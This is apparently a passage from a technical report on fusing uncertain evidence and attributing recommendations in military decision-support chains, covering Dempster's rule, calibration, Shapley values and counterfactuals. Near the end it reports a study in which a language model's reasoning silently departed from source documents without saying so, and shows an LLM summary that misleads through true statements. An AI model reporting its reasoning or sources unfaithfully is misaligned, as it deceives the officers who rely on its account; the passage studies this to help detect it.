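Another reply, which R Project's *Zadeh Example* attributes to Rolf Haenni (2005), is that the surprising result came from how Zadeh had modelled the situation, not from the rule. The first doctor never considered concussion, so the zero for concussion shouldn't count as ruling it out. The page reworks the case, assuming that the patient has what one doctor or the other diagnosed. With 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are about 50 to 1 against a tumour. Critics answer in *DSmT* that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open.

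Haenni's argument seems stronger, at least for practical purposes. Bayesian multiplication with equal starting odds also gives the tumour a probability of 1, so the problem isn't specific to Dempster's rule. It arises because each doctor gives zero to the other's diagnosis, which is a very strong claim. If each had given 0.01 to the other's diagnosis and 0.09 to the tumour, the result for the tumour would be 31%. Discounting works similarly, moving part of each report's mass to "any of the three" because the source may be unreliable. With 10% moved, the tumour gets 13%. But *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* raises the case where nobody has any information about reliability and the decision is still urgent, which discounting does not resolve.

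Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, used an electronic circuit to try to settle whether Dempster's rule gives the right answer in that example. Two sub-circuits sent currents through three lamps in the proportions of the doctors' opinions. With both switched on, the lamps' shares were about 45%, 45% and 10%, which is very different from Dempster's result. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the test doesn't establish that evidence from two sensors should combine the way currents do. Currents add when circuits join, so the box was bound to produce an average. The readings for the combined circuit also came from simulation software.

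In a military chain, certainty produced by contradiction looks the same on the screen as certainty produced by agreement, so the fusion step should pass on the amount of conflict together with its result. Smets's version does this, but *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* points out that the conflict approaches 1 as the number of combinations grows. If each new report clashes with only a tenth of the remaining mass, the conflict reaches 88% after twenty reports, and a real contradiction no longer stands out.

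Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent, so entering the same image report twice raises the belief in "military" from 0.60 to 0.84. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* gives a wider family of rules that includes Dempster's, but choosing among them again requires knowing how the sources depend on each other.

### How uncertainty gets lost between components

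The image alone made Ship A 60% likely to be military. Many classifiers pass on only their top label, so the next component receives the word "military". Suppose that component applies a rule: 90% of military ships on this course are heading for the undersea cable, against 10% of civilian ships. Given the bare label, it reports 90%. Carrying the probability through gives

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58.

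The officer sees 90% where the evidence supports 58%. Both components worked as designed, and the 32 points appeared in the connection between them.

Passing on probabilities helps only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out to be true. A common test groups a component's outputs by stated probability and compares that probability with the share that turned out to be true. If 75 of 100 ships given 90% are military, and 55 of 100 ships given 60% are, the gaps are 15 and 5 points, an average of 10. A program can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell military ships from others, as when it gives every ship off this coast a 20% chance of being military and 20% of them are. Calibration also depends on the conditions. A score of 0.80 from a classifier trained on 40% military ships is too high where only 20% are military.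 A chain can also be badly calibrated even if each of its components is well calibrated. In the case with three reports from one photograph, each ratio was correct by itself, and the error came from multiplying them.

A probability of 60% can also have different causes. If fog blurs a photograph of a kind of ship the classifier has seen thousands of times, the uncertainty comes from noise in the data and is called aleatoric. A clearer photograph would reduce it, but more training pictures wouldn't. If the photograph is sharp but shows a kind of vessel that was rare in training, the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and is called epistemic. Another photograph from the same satellite would then help very little. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett et al., 2020) takes up this distinction and argues that people can adjust their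 trust in a system quickly if it both explains its outputs and communicates its uncertainty.

Subjective logic is one way to pass on both kinds. It replaces a single probability with an opinion made of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. These values can be calculated from counts of evidence. With r cases for "military" and s against, the belief is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). To get a single probability back, the method adds a share of the uncertainty, here half, to the belief.

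| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability | After the cable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 3 against | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 58%, range 50% to 66% |
| 59 for, 39 against | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 60% | 58%, range 57% to 59% |

The ranges come from running the cable rule twice, once with all the uncertainty counted against "military" and once with all of it counted for "military". Both rows show 58%, so an officer can't distinguish them without the ranges. Seeing "50% to 66%" gives the officer a reason to ask for another source before sending the aircraft.

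Evidential deep learning trains a neural network to produce such counts itself. The network gives an amount of evidence for each class, rather than scores that always add up to 1, and training penalises it for assigning evidence to wrong classes. For an unfamiliar vessel, it should ideally assign almost no evidence to any class, which leaves the uncertainty close to 1. This isn't guaranteed, because the network learns to produce these amounts and can get them wrong for exactly the ships missing from its training data. Testers therefore have to try the network on kinds of vessel deliberately left out of training.

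### Old data

Data also become less certain with age. If Ship A can travel at up to 12 knots and nobody knows its course, it could be anywhere within an area of about 450 square nautical miles after one hour and 1,800 after two. Trackers allow for this by increasing the variance of the ship's estimated position. A tracker might start with a variance of 1 square kilometre and add 0.5 for every minute without a detection. After half an hour the variance would be 16 square kilometres, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 km.

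Classifier scores and database entries usually have no such mechanism, so a day-old 0.80 looks as good as a new one. To correct for the image's age, suppose there is now only a 50% chance that the photographed vessel is Ship A, and that otherwise it is another ship from the same traffic. Of all ships off this coast, 20% would get such a score (60% of the fifth that are military and 10% of the rest). The chance of seeing this score is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40 if Ship A is military, and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15 if it is civilian. The ratio falls from 6 to 2.7, and the fused result from 97% to 93%.

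How quickly to discount old evidence depends on the kind of fact. A ship's position goes out of date within minutes, but its owner may stay the same for decades. The receiving component therefore needs both the date of observation and a rule for discounting each kind of fact.

### One network or separate judgements

The systems described so far have a separate model for each source and a fusion step that combines the models' judgements. Engineers call this late fusion. In early fusion, one network takes in raw or lightly processed data from all the sources and learns to combine it. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) defines both terms. Many systems fall somewhere between the two.

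Early fusion can use connections between sources that are lost when each source is judged separately. For example, the raw data might show that the radar pulses came from a point three kilometres from the ship in the photograph. A late fusion step that receives only the scores 0.80 and 0.70 can't detect this.

Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from civilian tasks, and it is mixed. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026), averaging separate judgements scored 14.2 and 7.9 points lower than early fusion on two datasets, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Adding models that looked at several data types together closed the gap. In *Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026), a study of brain tumours, early fusion scored higher with three data types (0.854 to 0.804), but late fusion scored slightly higher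 with two of them (0.817 to 0.806). The late version gave the three data types equal weights, which diluted the strongest one. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) notes that early fusion often does worse in practice than methods that first process each type of data separately.

Both studies in which early fusion clearly won compared it with a weak baseline, an average that weighted the sources equally or almost equally. A military buyer should ask how early fusion compares with a late fusion step that weights its sources properly and also receives their positions and times.

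It is clearer that early fusion makes an output harder to trace to its sources. Raz and colleagues observe that once a network has learned to fuse several kinds of data, it is difficult to know which sensor contributed more to its output. The network gives no separate score for the photograph, like the earlier 0.80, that a person could check against the picture. If the coastal receiver is faulty, late fusion can drop the receiver's factor of 4 and recalculate, which gives 88%. A single network needs substitute values for the missing pulses, and its output may then depend on those values. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* adds that noise in one source can considerably degrade the whole result.

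*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) argues for late fusion in intensive care because hospitals can then validate and monitor each model separately, replace one without rebuilding the others, keep working when a source is missing, and see what each model contributed. These advantages also apply to a chain whose parts come from several suppliers and allies. Given the mixed evidence on accuracy, late fusion looks like the better default for advice that somebody may later have to trace. Early fusion should be used only where tests show a gain on the task in question.

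### Explaining a learned fusion rule

A late fusion step can also learn a readable rule from data. One candidate is the Choquet integral, which gives every group of sources a worth between 0 and 1, with 1 for the complete group. It sorts the sources from highest output to lowest and adds them to a group one at a time. It weights each output by how much its source raises the group's worth.

Anderson, Deardorff and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzzy Integral = Contextual Linear Order Statistic*, give a hypothetical example from mine clearance, with ground-penetrating radar, an infrared camera and an electromagnetic sensor. The radar alone has a worth of 0, and every other group has a worth of 1. If the radar reports 0.9, the camera 0.3 and the electromagnetic sensor 0.2, the result is

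0.9 × (0 − 0) + 0.3 × (1 − 0) + 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0.3.

The rule takes the highest report unless it comes from the radar, in which case it takes the middle one. For example, if the camera reports 0.9 and the radar 0.3, the result is 0.9. An engineer who knows what causes errors in ground-penetrating radar can judge whether the rule makes sense.

Islam, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks*, used the integral to fuse seven image networks that sort aerial photographs into 30 classes. Accuracy rose from 96.50% for the best single network to 97.41%. That removes about a quarter of the errors, though the figure given in the article's text is 40%. On a second dataset with 45 classes, accuracy rose from 96.11% to 97.34%.

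They then examined the learned rule. Each network's share of the total worth was between 0.141 and 0.147, where equal shares would be 0.143, and pairs of networks showed almost no interaction, so the integral had learned to take the average. They also repeated an earlier experiment with only three networks. When they trained a separate rule for each class, GoogLeNet had a share of 0.69 for photographs of bridges and ResNet50 had 0.25, while for mountains the shares were 0.32 and 0.64. These figures could help an engineer decide which network to rely on for each kind of scene, but Islam and colleagues could not explain why the classes differed.

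A year later, Anderson and colleagues examined integrals for the same seven networks on the same 30 classes, this time mostly with a separate rule for each class. Nearly all the integrals had learned to take the minimum, the lowest network score, whereas the earlier analysis had described the fusion as an average. The different set-ups may explain part of this discrepancy. A more basic reason is that the networks almost always agreed and were almost always certain. If all seven report 1.00, the average and the minimum are both 1.00, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them. But if six report 1.00 and one reports 0.20, the average is 0.89 and the minimum is 0.20.

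The explanation is therefore least dependable when the sources disagree, which is when an officer most needs it. Seven sources can be sorted in 5,040 orders, but the training data typically covered only about 60 of them. Islam and colleagues describe indices that measure how much of the rule the training data supported. A headquarters should ask for these figures with any description of the rule.

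Size is another limit, since ten sources have 1,024 possible groups and twenty have over a million. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) uses a version that considers only single sources and pairs, so twenty sources need 400 weights. The smaller of two values acts as a soft "and", and the larger as a soft "or". A rule for the ship might be

0.4 × record + 0.6 × the smaller of image and emissions.

With 0.9 for the record, 0.8 for the image and 0.7 for the emissions, the result is 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.78. Each source's overall share is its own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to, which gives 0.4 for the record and 0.3 for each of the others. These shares describe the rule in general, but tonight, raising the image value from 0.8 to 1.0 would not change the result, because the emissions value is lower.

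Recent studies have tried to divide credit among the inputs of less readable fusion networks, often with Shapley values, a method from game theory. An input's credit depends on which other inputs the network receives. *Merit* (2026) examines a system that uses brain recordings and behaviour to work out what a listener is attending to. Adding the behavioural data raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.82, but the network then relied less on the same brain recordings, and their credit fell from 0.40 to 0.22. Similarly, a low credit for the emissions report wouldn't mean that the emissions were uninformative, because another source may have supplied the same information.

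The credit each source receives also depends on the fusion method. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared two ways of joining brain scans with clinical data, and the same patients' clinical data received different credit under each. A supplier's update to the fusion network could therefore change the stated reasons for a recommendation even if the evidence stayed the same. Credit also depends on how small contributions are added up. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* found that averages and sums over a model's features measure different things, and concluded that researchers must state and justify which they used.

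Researchers can also measure how much a network gains from combinations of inputs. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) subtracts the sum of two inputs' separate effects from their joint effect, which leaves zero if the contributions simply add. The study reports evidence that they do add in predicting survival with brain tumours, a field where earlier researchers had credited gains to synergy without measuring it. If a military fusion network gave the same result, a sum of separate judgements could replace it with little loss, and the officer would get a table like the one for the ship.

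The work closest to military sensing measures each source's contribution case by case. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (2026) tests counterfactually how much a photograph and a radar image each help to detect objects in a given scene. *ReSPEC* (2026) scores a camera, an infrared sensor, radar and a depth sensor by how sensitive each detection is to each input, then passes the scores to a program that reconfigures the sensors. The explanation therefore affects the system's later inputs. If the program turns down a useful sensor because its score was low, later recommendations will lack that sensor's evidence.

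## Dividing a recommendation among its inputs

When a fusion step multiplies odds, the logarithms of the inputs' odds add up to the logarithm of the result, so the result can be divided exactly among the inputs. Few other components are this simple. For the rest, researchers usually start from the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game. In a decision support system, the players are the inputs and the gain is a change in the output.

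### Averaging over every order

Suppose a headquarters recommends inspecting a ship if the image classifier or the emission classifier raises a flag and the ship's track enters a protected zone around an undersea cable. With x1 for the image flag, x2 for the emissions flag and x3 for the track, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

max(x1, x2) · x3.

Tonight all three inputs are 1, so the output is 1. To say what each input contributed, someone must first choose a baseline, a case to compare with tonight's. Here the baseline is a ship with no flags, outside the zone. Its inputs and output are all 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide among the inputs.

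The calculation switches the inputs from 0 to 1 one at a time and credits the input that changes the output. The credited input depends on the order of switching, so the calculation goes through every order.

| Order of switching | Input that changes the output |
|---|---|
| Image, emissions, track | Track |
| Emissions, image, track | Track |
| Image, track, emissions | Track |
| Emissions, track, image | Track |
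| Track, image, emissions | Image |
| Track, emissions, image | Emissions |

An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. The track gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each flag gets 1/6. The general formula for input i among n inputs is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output's change from the baseline when only the inputs in S have tonight's values. *Compositional RL* (2026), which divides credit among language models that work together, explains that the fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the track, the sets with one flag contribute 1/6 each and the set with both flags contributes 1/3, which again adds up to 2/3.

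The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets nothing, and when two outputs are added together, each input's share of the sum equals its shares of the two outputs added together.

Exact calculation soon takes a lot of computing time. Thirty inputs have over a billion combinations, and a photograph has far more than thirty pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Most software therefore samples some of the orders or uses a shortcut that fits one type of model.

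### Passing credit back through a chain

In a chain, other models come between the original inputs and the recommendation. An engineer can treat the whole chain as one function and rerun it thousands of times with altered inputs. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) offers a faster method, G-DeepSHAP, which works backwards from the last model.

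Suppose an ally's model turns a photograph and a recording of radar pulses into a probability that Ship A is military. The headquarters' model turns that probability and the ship's position into an inspection priority. The baseline is an ordinary cargo ship.

| | Baseline ship | Ship A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Inspection priority | 30 | 70 | 40 |

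1. The headquarters explains its own model. Of the 40 extra points, 30 come from the ally's probability and 10 from the position.
2. The ally explains its model. Of the rise of 0.60, the photograph accounts for 0.40 and the pulses for 0.20.
3. The photograph made two thirds of that rise, so it gets two thirds of the 30 points, which is 20. The pulses get 10.

The final shares are 20 for the photograph, 10 for the pulses and 10 for the position, which add up to 40. Chen and colleagues call step 3 the generalized rescale rule. The rule divides each input's contribution to an intermediate output by the total change in that output, then multiplies by the credit the intermediate output received. The fractions at each stage add up to 1, so the total stays the same however many models the chain has.

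The rule works with any explanation method whose shares add up. Chen and colleagues use one method for neural networks, another for decision trees and an exact formula for linear models. They repeat the calculation for many baseline cases and average the results. Another rule adds up the shares of related inputs, so that an officer could see one number for a photograph instead of one for each pixel.

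The rule works poorly when an intermediate output stays at its baseline value. Suppose the photograph raises the ally's probability by 0.30 and a fishing licence lowers it by 0.30. The two effects cancel, so the rule sets both shares to 0 and the officer never learns that two strong pieces of evidence conflicted.

The method appeals to coalitions mainly because no member has to hand over its model. The headquarters sends the ally the number 30, and the ally sends back 20 and 10. Both sides must agree to take part and to use the same baselines. The headquarters can check that the ally's two numbers add up to 30, but not that the ally divided the 30 correctly.

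Small errors can also build up from stage to stage. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) analyses a similar way of passing explanations from owner to owner, and considers a chain in which every model hands on what it receives unchanged. If each owner's explanation overstates by 5%, for example, the overstatement reaches 28% after five stages. The rescale rule prevents this drift by fixing the total, but each owner can still divide the total wrongly.

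### Testing the shares by removing inputs

Chen and colleagues tested their method mainly by removal, also called ablation. The tester ranks the inputs of a case by their shares, then replaces them one at a time with typical values, starting with the largest positive share, and records the output after each replacement. If the shares are faithful to the model, the output should fall quickly. Removing the inputs with the most negative shares should make it rise.

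The comparison was with KernelSHAP, IME and LIME, three established methods that rerun the whole chain on altered inputs.

| Chain | Removal test | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score and credit score feeding a bank's model | Top 5 of 22 inputs | Close to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME |
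| Image network feeding decision trees that recognise a handwritten zero | Top 10% of pixels | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME | About 10 times faster |
| Model predicting deaths, followed by a calculation of its error | Inputs in order of their effect on the error | Best for negative shares, close to the best for positive ones | About 100 times faster |

The bank example is the closest to a military chain with several owners. If the bank explains only its own model, an applicant learns that the fraud score and the credit score mattered most. Passing the attribution back through the models that produced those scores shows which facts drove them, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and how recently the applicant had fallen behind on a payment. The data came from real homeowners, but the companies were simulated. One team built all three models and trained even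 the "fraud" model to predict repayment. The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic of the exchange but did not test whether rival firms or allied armies would cooperate.

In the example about deaths, the researchers planted a fault by recording people's weight in pounds instead of kilograms for two of the survey's two-year cycles. Dividing up the model's error, instead of its prediction, exposed the fault among people who had died but not among those who survived. The same approach could reveal that a sensor had started reporting in kilometres instead of nautical miles, but only once someone knew what the ships really were.

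The shares assigned to intermediate outputs can also be informative. In the preprint *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), five networks predicted deaths and a final model combined their predictions. When the final model consisted of decision trees, a high prediction from one network lowered the combined prediction, so an analyst who saw only that network's output would have misread its role.

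Removal has a weakness as a test of faithfulness because it uses only the order of the shares, not their size. Two methods that rank the inputs identically get the same result even if one gives the top input half the credit and the other gives it two thirds.

### Two answers for one rule

The inspection rule produces that disagreement. Suppose the headquarters implements the rule as two components. The first puts out an alert if either flag is up, and the second multiplies the alert by the track. Working backwards from the output, we give the alert and the track 1/2 each, because the second component needs both. We then split the alert's 1/2 equally between the two flags.

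| | Image flag | Emissions flag | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Stage by stage | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The difference comes from the two orders that place the track between the flags. The whole-chain calculation credits the track in both, because one flag is already up. The second component receives only a single alert, so the track cannot come between the flags at that stage. In the four remaining orders, the track gets the credit twice and each flag once, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

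An officer who wants to know how strongly the recommendation depends on each original source should use the whole-chain shares. They give the track a larger share because it has no substitute, whereas either flag can replace the other. The stage-by-stage shares suit an engineer who wants to know how much the final component relied on the alert and how much the alert component relied on each flag.

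The shares also change if a supplier merges the two components into one program that gives the same output for every input. Calculated stage by stage, the merged program's shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, which requires programs with identical outputs to have identical shares. They recommend the method for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions they prefer exact calculation or interpretable models, although separate ownership of the components may rule out both.

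With four original sources, as in the ship example, an exact calculation over the whole chain needs only 16 combinations of sources for each baseline. A headquarters that can run the chain up to the ranking therefore has little reason to approximate.

### What the shares leave open

Even exact shares depend on the baseline. If the headquarters compares tonight's ship with an unflagged ship that is already inside the protected zone, the track gets 0 and each flag gets 1/2. Chen and colleagues found the same effect when they explained the predicted risk of death of a 74-year-old man. His age and sex mattered a great deal when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered more. It is best to state the comparison along with the shares, as in "compared with other ships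 in the zone, the image flag contributed half."

Correlated inputs raise a different problem, because to calculate v(S) the software must fill in values for the inputs outside S. If it uses values that usually occur with the known ones, an input the model never reads can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does read. Chen and colleagues instead fill in baseline values and ignore the correlation, so only inputs the model uses get credit.

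Neither choice exposes double counting. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that if either of two identical models can do a job alone, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although the second adds nothing to the first. Similarly, the flags in the inspection rule each get 1/6 whether they come from two sensors or one photograph.

Filling in baseline values can create impossible combinations, such as a photograph of a warship with the radar pulses of a fishing boat. A model's output for such a combination may be meaningless, but it still counts in the average. Baselines that resemble the case reduce this problem. They also did better in the removal test in the study of older men, but the test favoured them because it replaced the removed inputs with averages for older men.

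A share also describes the system's calculation, not what would happen in the world. Changing Ship A's database record could alter its share and its ranking, but not who operates the ship. A share also differs from an average causal effect. In an example from *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts heart attacks from body-mass index and sleep. Based on average effects, one person's risk would be 9 percentage points above the baseline, but the model predicts 11 because the two factors reinforce each other. Attribution divides those 11 points between the factors, perhaps as 6.5 and 4.5. These shares don't predict how much the risk would fall if the person slept longer.

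A buyer who can run a secret model may still be able to estimate how much each input contributed to a recommendation. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values for a language-model agent's tools by switching different sets of tools on and off and comparing the responses, without access to the model's internals. The scores were consistent across runs and separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones.

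If a supplier shares only past inputs and outputs, the buyer can only guess how much each input contributed to a recommendation. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a network that estimates these contributions from such records, but notes that two models can make identical predictions and still have different Shapley values. A contract should therefore give the buyer the right to run each component on inputs the buyer chooses.

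### Credit for the links

Giving the database record a single share of the credit does not show whether the record affected the summary directly or through the fusion step. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the links of a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what.

The Shapley Flow paper uses the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which affect whether the pavement is wet. The model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness directly. A method that ignores this causal graph gives the season no credit, while one that credits only the original causes gives it all the credit. Shapley Flow assigns a share of the credit to each link in the graph, so a reader can trace the season's influence.

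The software removes a link by having the receiving component keep using the sender's baseline value while everything else updates. It adds the links back in many orders, following each change through to the output before starting the next. The credit entering any intermediate component equals the credit leaving it. Across any cut that separates the sources from the output, the credit adds up to the full change in the output.

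For the inspection rule, Shapley Flow gives 1/6 to each flag's link to the alert, 1/3 to the alert's link to the final component and 2/3 to the track's link. These values match the whole-chain shares and also show the alert's contribution. Merging the two components would not change the original inputs' credit, because Shapley Flow is implementation-invariant.

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where the right answer is known, using a random artificial graph and health data on 9,932 people. Over 1,000 test cases on each dataset, it made no error on direct or indirect effects, while each of the three rival methods made errors on at least one kind. But linear models are the easy case because the order of the changes doesn't matter. For nonlinear models, the paper offers illustrations instead of such tests. In one, a method that fills in correlated values made older age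 look protective, although older age was associated with earlier death in the data.

Someone has to supply the graph. Wang and colleagues built theirs for the health data from limited knowledge and call it an oversimplification. Engineers of a military chain have an advantage because they know which program feeds which, but they know much less about the links outside the software, such as how a ship's mission affects both its course and its radio use.

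Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow lets only the starting points of the graph contribute anything new, so an intermediate component gets no credit for its own information. Suppose a radar reports an alarm level of 1. A tracker receives that level, adds 1 from its own data and outputs 2, and the recommendation uses the higher of the two levels. All baselines are 0. A method that treats each component's output as one unit credits the radar with 1/2 and the tracker with 3/2, because in half of the orders in which the components can be added, the tracker comes first and its 2 already includes the radar's 1. Sun and colleagues' method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on single links and credits each component with 1.

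Shapley Flow also gives 1 and 1 if the graph has a separate starting point for the tracker's own data. Wang and colleagues added such points in their health example, so the objection applies more to graphs that omit them than to the method. A graph of a military chain should therefore include a starting point for every component's private data.

### Components as players

An investigator may care more about which component to repair than about inputs. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) examines a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, built from models, fixed rules and language models that act as judges. The paper defines what switching off means for each kind of component: a rule never fires, a judge abstains, and a checking step lets its input through. An auditor can then rerun the system with any set of components switched off.

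Three measurements follow: whether a component was a source of a particular decision, how much credit it gets overall, and how much of an earlier signal's effect passes through it. The components' credits add up to the difference between the decision's probability with every component on and its probability with every component off. For the ship, the third measurement could show how much of the database record's influence on the summary bypassed the fusion step.

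*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) divides the error in a forecast of loan losses among the three models that jointly produce it. Once the actual figures are known, the method uses them as a baseline and replaces them with the models' estimates in every combination to calculate each model's share of the error.

A similar calculation helps with the mistaken advice "Ship B first". Correcting either the record or the track alone would repair the advice, but correcting the classifiers would repair it only if both were corrected. If further corrections never undo a repair, the Shapley shares of the repair are 5/12 each for the record and the track and 1/12 each for the classifiers. The classifiers therefore receive a share, although correcting one input at a time would miss their effect.

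For language-model agents, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) traces an action back to earlier messages, tool results and stored memories. It identifies the steps that sharply raised the likelihood of the agent's action, then looks within those steps for the sentences responsible. Unlike most work on finding faults in logs, the method also works on actions that didn't fail.

Some faults begin before a system enters service. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divides credit among the stages of a model's training and checks the result by leaving out a stage and retraining the later one. This removal test is demanding, and only a developer with the saved intermediate versions can run it.

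### What would have changed the recommendation

An officer may find a counterfactual explanation easier to use than fractions showing each input's share of the recommendation. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) credits Wachter and colleagues with one of the earliest uses of the idea in machine learning, in a method that needs no access to a model's internals.

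For the inspection rule, the smallest change that would cancel the recommendation is to move the track out of the protected zone. Lowering both flags would also cancel it, but lowering only one would not. An officer who doubts the photograph therefore learns that the recommendation would stand without it, which the officer couldn't tell from its share of 1/6.

There are often several valid counterfactuals. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) notes that it is unclear how many to show, and that existing methods explain one output at a time rather than a group of models that share inputs. In a chain of components, an engineer must also choose where to make the change. Changing the database record to "cargo vessel" would change the fused probability, the ranking and the summary. If the engineer changes only the fused probability, the record stays the same, and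 the summary could still describe Ship A as a naval vessel.

The change that a counterfactual describes must also be possible. A counterfactual that turns a warship into a cargo ship but leaves it carrying missiles is no help. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) uses rules about which inputs depend on which, and produces a path of changes from the current outcome to the desired one. The method uses algorithms that learn readable rules, so it would suit components in the middle of a military chain better than it would suit an image network.

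People also tend to read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a bank that tells an applicant what account balance would have been enough for a loan. The applicant assumes that a higher balance would also be enough, but with a complex model it might not be. The ship's ranking formula avoids this problem because a higher probability always gives a higher score. If a neural network ranked the ships instead, an officer told that one more radar detection would have put Ship B first could not assume that two more would also have done so.

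## Explanations written by language models

A calculation produces counterfactuals and shares of credit as numbers, but most officers will read them as sentences. In the ship example, a language model writes those sentences from the ranked list, the fused probability and the database record.

Anyone who repeats an exact Shapley calculation gets the same shares. But a language model selects which inputs to mention, their order and the words that connect them, and its selection may differ the next time. It can also add material from its training, so a sentence about Ship A may contain information that no component supplied.

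The resulting text can include a summary of other components' outputs, citations to sources and an account of the model's own reasoning.

| Text | Faithful if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: "The image classifier gives 0.80 for military" | It matches the outputs and omits none that decided the recommendation | Compare each statement with the log, and rerun the chain to find what decided the order |
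| Citation: "Naval vessel (database entry 2)" | The source supports the statement, and the model used it | Read the source, then remove or alter it and run the model again |
| Account of reasoning: "I relied mainly on the photograph" | It names the factors that drove the answer and no others | Change a factor and see whether the answer changes as the account implies |

An account of the language model's reasoning explains a recommendation only if that model made a choice that affected the recommendation. In the ship example, the ranking model sets the order, so if the language model writes "I put Ship A first because", the explanation is a guess about another program. The account would matter more in a system where a language model helps to pick targets, which is how the BBC's sources described Maven.

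### A misleading summary made of true statements

Suppose the coastal receiver has picked up nothing from Ship A tonight. As in the earlier example of copied reports, the satellite photograph raises the probability that the ship is military from 20% to 60%, and Clerk 2 bases the "naval vessel" entry on that photograph. The fusion step uses the provenance record to count the photograph only once, and outputs 0.60. But the database entry also goes directly to the language model, without its provenance.

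Ship A is eight minutes from the aircraft, so it scores 0.60 / 8 = 0.075, against 0.020 for Ship B. The language model writes: "Inspect Ship A first. Imagery and a database record both indicate a naval vessel."

| Part of the summary | What the log and reruns show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspect Ship A first" | Ship A is at the top of the list | True |
| "Imagery and a database record […] indicate a naval vessel" | The photograph favours "military", and the entry reads "naval vessel" | True, but leaves out the 40% chance that the ship is civilian |
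| "both" | The entry came from the photograph | Misleads, because one source looks like two |
| The second sentence as the reason for the first | Without the photograph and the entry, Ship A scores 0.20 / 8 = 0.025 and stays first | Misleads |
| No mention of distance | At 40 minutes, Ship A scores 0.60 / 40 = 0.015 and drops to second | The deciding factor, the track, is missing |

A checker that compared each statement with its source would pass the whole summary. It takes the provenance record to find the copied entry and a rerun to find the missing track. An officer who read the summary might send the crew out expecting a confirmed warship. A faithful version would be: "Ship A ranks first because the aircraft can reach it in eight minutes. Based on one photograph, it is 60% likely to be military, and the database entry comes from the same photograph."

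Summaries can also depart from their inputs outright. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of three models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to source documents. GPT-4o's most common failure was a silent override, in which the reasoning discussed the document's structure but never mentioned departing from its content. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning chains classed as faithful.

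### Whether the model used what it cites

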